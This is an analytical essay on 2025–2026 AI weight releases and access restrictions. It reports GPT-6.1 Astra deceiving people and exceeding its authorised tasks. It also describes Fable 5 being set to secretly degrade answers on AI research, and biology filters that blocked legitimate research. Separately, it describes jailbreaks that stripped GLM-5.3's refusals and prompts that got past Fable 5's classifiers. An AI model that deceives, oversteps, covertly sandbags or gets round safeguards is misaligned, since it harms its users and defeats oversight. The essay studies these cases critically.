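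Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT and co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, wanted companies to disclose such findings carefully but opposed slowing the research. Her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) appeared the day before the joint statement. People trust a cipher largely because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so she sees attacks by AI as continuing the testing that makes encryption stronger. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the recent findings showed that current encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to prepare faster and to build systems whose encryption they could easily replace.

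Her main argument against a pause was that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this, since two companies had found weaknesses independently, and a third might do the same without telling anyone. "American labs are not the only research labs," the companies wrote. A pause would still make sense if theft were the greater danger, because spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. But a pause would also leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first.

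## Companies that publish their weights

Companies built most of the powerful language models whose weights anyone can now download. Meta published the best known of them, and it has changed its policy several times. OpenAI and Google kept more and more of their work private after 2020, which made it look as if companies in general were closing their models while universities kept theirs open.

### Meta's changing policy

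In November 2022, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarise research and write scientific articles, but users found that the articles sounded plausible and were sometimes false or offensive. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, though The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the code stayed available. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, later said the company had "probably misjudged" what people would expect from a research project, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Two weeks after the demonstration, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up, but OpenAI warned users about this and kept it running.

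Meta was more careful with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial work. When asked why researchers had to fill in a form, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". By his account, Meta restricted LLaMA more because of the reaction to Galactica than because of any harm Galactica had done.

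About a week later, somebody posted a download link for LLaMA's weights on 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people already had.

In July 2023, Meta offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest competitors, needed its permission. Llama 3 followed in 2024, with up to 405 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that year that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system and did not make its money by selling access to models. Publishing weights therefore cost Meta less revenue than it would have cost OpenAI.

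Meta changed direction on publishing weights twice in 2026. Critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained answers to the tests used to rate it, and Meta had reorganised its AI laboratories. In April it released a new model, Muse Spark, without the weights. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers who had built projects on Llama. In August, Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised those of a newer Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

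The promised weights appeared on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It can run on two Apple desktop computers.

Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework. Meta published a model card with detailed results but said the full evaluation report would come "soon", so people could download the model before they could read the report. It did not release the training data.

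Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, days earlier and kept its weights private. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. Meta now publishes a model somewhat weaker than its best, which limits the danger and leaves it a stronger model to sell.

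### DeepSeek and the Chinese releases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek licensed people to use, alter and sell it freely, and described the training method in an accompanying paper. R1 roughly matched much more expensive American models, and its release caused what CyberScoop called a panic in US markets. In September, *Nature* published the paper after peer review, a step OpenAI had never taken with its GPT-4 report.

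A committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

DeepSeek's founder gave his reasons for openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that the company lost little by publishing and that it helped attract talented people, who like to see others build on their work. He also thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead. Company laboratories had similar reasons for sharing models before 2019.

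In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) describes a larger commercial strategy. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for access to their best models. Low prices attract developers, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more developers. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong adds that this cycle helps Chinese companies keep their models close to the best American ones despite having less computing power.

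OpenAI joined these companies in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2.

| Model | Weights published | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, until the leak |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Free for most businesses |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Almost no restrictions |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Almost no restrictions |
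| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Almost no restrictions, after a two-week delay |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Free for many developers, with commercial limits |

The idea that universities are open and companies are closed fits training data better than it fits weights. None of the companies in the table published the full text it had trained these models on. The projects that published all or much of their training text were mostly academic and non-profit, such as BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

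### A test for marginal risk

By 2024, researchers were arguing about whether public weights were dangerous, often without saying what they were comparing them with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test with six steps. Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host such models. The paper applies the test to fake sexual images of real people, among other misuses:

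1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000.
3. **List the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit coordinates removals across several of them.
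4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and pass the result to people with no technical skill. Victims had already suffered harm from this.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** The generators run on a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose.
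6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Other people can then see what would change the conclusion.

The same steps led to a different result for software that finds security flaws. Hackers already had free tools for this, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no one who had succeeded in doing it with an open model. They also doubted that a company selling access could reliably tell an attacker from a programmer checking code. They said this result depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers.

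Kapoor and colleagues then rated seven earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left out steps. One study, for instance, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people could already find such information on the internet. The team said that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it did not show by itself that public weights had increased the risk.

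This test is clearly better than Kilcher's question about GPT-4chan, because it requires someone to look for an answer. It is harder to settle who should have to supply the evidence. The best evidence of added harm is a record of people using a model to cause it, which becomes available only after the weights are public. If developers may publish until someone has such evidence, the first sufficiently dangerous model will pass the test.

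A presidential order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, to study whether the government should restrict open weights. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to restrict them or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if a model crossed them. Companies could keep publishing weights in the meantime.

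### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it trained harmful versions of the model itself, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. A company that offers a model through an API can test the version its customers will use, but one that publishes weights also has to consider how other people might modify them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two such versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for doing them well while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release either version.

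According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of two questions OpenAI wanted to answer was whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of OpenAI's risk framework, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Neither version reached that level. Both did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI sold access to and had rated below High.

The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would give people abilities in biology that no other open model offered. On most tests, some other open model already scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not advance it substantially.

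OpenAI tested the model more harshly than most attackers could have, because it used its own training software and engineers. But it could test only what was possible in 2025, and people will be able to fine-tune gpt-oss with methods invented later. OpenAI's second question compared the model with existing ones, and any such comparison can miss a gradual increase in danger. If ten companies in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they may have added a great deal. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, similarly wants people to judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. OpenAI's first question did set a fixed limit on what the model could do.

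### Training a model without hazardous text

A developer who expects people to remove safeguards can try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. Evo 2's developers tried this with viruses. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested the idea on language models.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material about biological threats. Their filter first searched for documents containing suspicious terms. A small classifier then checked those documents so that harmless articles using the same words could be kept. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

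The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted attacks in which the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

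These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish weights, but they also show that a filtered model can still use the missing information when a search tool or a user's prompt supplies it. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed, although the study of protein models mentioned earlier found larger filtered models harder to restore. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a security flaw as to exploit it.

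### GLM-5.3 and what nobody can take back

Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu, trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. In August 2026, it announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners try the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary caution with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of requiring organisations to register to use their best hacking models.

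Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and people who write free software should have such tools too. It had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had built systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. But someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the trained refusals remain.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result so far from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model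 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

If publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 was a mistake, Z.ai cannot correct it. Z.ai can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it. This irreversibility is the best argument against publishing the weights of a very capable model, and it doesn't require proof that disaster is likely. As Crootof argued about GPT-2, a developer who waits can still publish later.

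How much the release added to the risk depends on how far ahead defenders were. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, implies that the previous version was about four months behind in hacking and six overall. So the assumption that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 still held in 2026, but with a lead of only a few months, and only for defenders who could use the closed models and had repaired their systems in time.

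The case for publishing weights is that outsiders can study the model independently. Z.ai's competitors and a foreign government could study GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai for an account or promising to let it see the results. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Closed models' safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as studies of online behavior that may need a model to imitate abusive users. Few university groups could afford the computing to train Llama 2, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, but any of them could download the trained model.

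Outsiders cannot check everything about a model from its weights. Some people suspected that Llama 4 had been trained on the answers to its tests, but they had only the model and not the training data that could have settled the matter. A company could also satisfy some researchers without publishing anything if it ran their experiments for them, as Shevlane proposed, and outsiders trusted it to do so honestly.

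Both arguments seem sound, but they apply most strongly to different models. Researchers can learn a great deal from a model somewhat behind the best, and publishing one does little harm if attackers already have something similar. The danger of an irreversible mistake is greatest with the most capable models. This favours something like Meta's current practice, provided the company tests each model before release as seriously as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

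### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

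The chairmen found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They compared the trend to American networks' purchases of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later spent billions of dollars to remove that equipment. They argued that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because people can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and train on it.

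Their warning about dependence is only partly convincing. They reported that some new Chinese licences require large customers to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change could hurt a company that needs the next version. But Airbnb already has the weights it uses, and no Chinese company can take them back. Airbnb would be more vulnerable if it relied on a foreign developer's API. Running the model on American computers also avoids a problem the House committee found in 2025, that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China.

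The chairmen have better evidence of a danger from hacking. They wrote that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited press reports that an attacker had broken into several South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese tool that used a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights, so the attack alone does not show that public weights made it possible.

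*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an American open-weight initiative to compete with them. The chairmen did not propose that companies stop publishing weights. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announcement says the committees also examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. An American alternative would address their worries about Beijing's influence, but if it were as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals could download it and remove its safeguards just as cheaply.

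## The 2026 models limited to approved users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at hacking. It gave the model to about 50 organisations and said it did not plan to make it generally available. This was stricter than Z.ai's brief delay of GLM-5.3 months later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's staff used it for a few weeks and found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting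 to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability to program and reason. That makes them hard to leave out of a model that the company also sells as a programming assistant.

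Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair the flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but Anthropic named no university among them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

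For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but anyone who later sees it can check that it matches the hash. Anthropic could therefore prove later what it had found and when, without helping attackers in the meantime. Szilard's group had wanted the *Physical Review* to do much the same for papers on fission.

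Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI could show only samples of convincing text, while Anthropic could point to specific software flaws that maintainers had since fixed. Defenders could also use the delay to fix more flaws.

Outside opinion was therefore more favorable than in 2019. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released their best proprietary models.

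Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Most of the danger comes from exploiting flaws, while defenders benefit mostly from finding them. If other developers kept to the trend, defenders had about seven months before another model could exploit flaws as well as Mythos, roughly the most time that staged release had gained for GPT-2.

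On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The company did not say in its announcement how many of these an older tool would also have caught, which Epoch AI was unsure about. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project.

OpenAI was running a similar trusted access programme for its own hacking models. Under trusted access, a company lets only vetted people use a model, or lets them use it with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that the two companies now helped decide which defenders got the best tools. Security firms had previously competed on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed the approval of an AI company, which might sell security products of its own.

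### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, to the public with some abilities blocked. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same weights with some safeguards removed, and is available only to vetted users.

Fable 5 works with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation, the collection of a model's answers to train a copy. In Shevlane's terms, the checks for hacking and biology are use controls, and the check for distillation is a control on reproduction. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions switched models, and that the rest were effectively as good as sessions with Mythos 5.

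In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when its classifiers were on, although the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic said that preventing every such technique was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for business customers, so staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

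The filters on biology were much broader than those on earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions describes an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits Anthropic's fear that Mythos 5 can replace rare expertise that somebody developing a weapon would also need.

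Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. It also acknowledged that filters offer no protection against theft. A sophisticated government that tried hard could have a significant chance of using the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though the company did not think governments were making this a priority.

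This caution also hindered biologists with harmless projects. By August, Anthropic had narrowed the filters, but Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". University laboratories that wanted the full model had to apply for it.

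### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 covered the filters on hacking, biology and distillation. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, the company disclosed another restriction, on work that could help someone build a leading language model. The company's examples were software for the first, largest stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

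Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which was that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well than it could, rather than hand it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answer: altering the user's prompt, adding a pattern to the model's internal activations that pushed its answers in a chosen direction, or using a small set of additional trained weights.

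Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up the development of AI. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it said a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break them.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company also said that this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent only an average share of all traffic, around 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They were probably heavier users than average, so the real share was probably lower, but it could still have been a noticeable part of an AI research group's work.

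Within hours, researchers were complaining that they could no longer tell whether an idea was bad or Fable 5's answer had been weakened. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable 5 how to speed up a training run, follows the advice, and sees no improvement. Normally she would conclude that the method does not work. Under the hidden limits, she might have spent a week's computing budget testing advice that was weakened because a filter wrongly flagged her question. The same problem could have affected anyone trying to measure how good Fable 5 was at AI research.

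Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes Interconnects, objected mostly to the concealment. He thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on hacking and biology, even if they were annoying. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well, and suspected that it was protecting its lead.

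Other critics disliked the restriction itself. Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who had defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such abilities in a few companies would slow science.

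Howard's argument is hard to answer with the reasons Anthropic gave. If the danger is that AI develops too fast, Anthropic's research contributes to it as much as anyone's. Anthropic's other reason was that competitors might have weaker safeguards, which would justify treating developers differently based on their safeguards. But its filter checked the subject of a request, not the developer's safeguards, so a university group with 20 graphics processors could trigger it as easily as a large competitor.

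Anthropic gave way on 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 visibly, as it already did with those about hacking and biology, and would give API users a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for originally hiding the filter. Users can probe a visible filter by trying different wordings until one gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden filter can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The reasoning is sound as engineering, and Anthropic did warn that the visible filter might block more harmless requests. But the hidden filter was more accurate only on average, and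 the people it wrongly caught had no way to find out and complain.

Willison was glad that the secrecy had ended but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued instead that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly commercial, reasons to keep rivals from using its model to build their own, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits.

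The restriction remains in place in its visible form. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and noted the change at the front. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that are visibly passed to an Opus model. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, gives these refusals their own label, "frontier_llm", and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger them. Anthropic charges for such requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything. It says it does this in categories where it measures few mistakes, to discourage organised attempts to get around its safeguards.

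Some articles still describe the original policy as though it were in force. *Behold Mythos!*, for instance, states that Fable 5 "degrades its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI". Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, correctly reports that the hidden enforcement lasted "barely two days", but describes the switches for hacking and biology as quiet, although Anthropic had announced from the start that users would see them.

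Anthropic's explanation of the filter has shifted too. In the system card, the company justified it by citing the danger of speeding up AI development. In its instructions for programmers, the company describes the same filter as covering help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic has stated both motives openly, but a researcher whose request is refused cannot tell which applied. Security professionals who run into the filters can apply for verification, but on the help page Anthropic offers people who build models only a way to send feedback.

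Outsiders learned about the hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them. Otherwise, researchers would have found it very hard to prove they existed. This is also a reason to let outsiders examine how a company runs its models.

### The government steps in

In late May, the White House postponed an executive order on advanced AI that it had seemed ready to sign. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that federal agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would bring their most advanced models to the government before release.

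Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government can therefore test a model before it reaches the public, and even before it reaches the companies that the developer has chosen to help defend against attacks.

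Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it had come in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

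Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

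This argument about marginal risk is strong if the tests were fair, because attackers would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was explaining why its own product should be back on sale. It adds that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests in everyday programming more often than before. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

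The three weeks bear out Shevlane's point that governments can regulate a company that controls access to its model. A letter like this could not have recalled GLM-5.3. But people who use a model through its maker's computers can lose it overnight because of a decision they had no part in. The directive also covered foreign students and professors at American universities, whatever they were working on. A laboratory in the middle of an experiment with Fable 5 had to wait.

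Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. It also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. They would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the jailbreak in that report would have scored low on the first measure. A scale agreed in advance might have prevented the shutdown if officials had accepted the scores.

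Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all leading developers. It had just seen how much a voluntary framework depended on officials' judgment. The administration later reviewed unreleased models largely in secret, which suggests that much still depends on that judgment.

### Later versions and a model OpenAI shelved

Anthropic has kept the two-form arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as identical models with different safeguards. Fable 5.1's filters are somewhat looser in that any user may have it look for flaws in source code. On 6 October, the company reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, with existing Glasswing members in the one called Specialized Access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it also announced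 $35 million in credits for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the newest pair, appeared in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version. Companies can also benefit from it indirectly through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for flaws and provides repairs without giving the customer unrestricted use of the model.

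The same page reports that without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on two hacking tests, scoring 81.3% against 78.3% on one of them. Opus 5.5 is outside the restricted Mythos class, so the skill that led Anthropic to withhold a model in April had reached its ordinary product line by the autumn. Classifiers are now the main barrier between most users and that skill.

| Model | First announced or reported | Status in early December 2026 |
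|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Never public; partners could move to Mythos 5 from June |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Public again since 1 July, with visible limits |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Never public; newer versions have followed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Public, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Vetted security teams and life scientists only |
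| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Shelved; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back for a different reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

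Trusted access would not have solved this problem. Vetting users guards against misuse, but a model that exceeds its instructions is a risk even with an honest user. OpenAI's decision is also hard to explain as a commercial move, because the company gave up a planned product while its competitors were releasing theirs. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The delay was short, however, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. People outside the company could not check how much had improved, because they had no GPT-6.1 to compare it with.

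### Who gets to look inside

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, all four of its research partners were academic institutions. In 2026, the outsiders with the most access to the leading companies come from specialist evaluation groups.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now had access much like that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

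| | GPT-2 partners, 2019 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three universities and the Middlebury Institute | Six METR staff | Four organisations, none of them a university |
| Access | The withheld model, for one approved project | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Company's power over publication | Could refuse permission on safety grounds | Narrow redactions but no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

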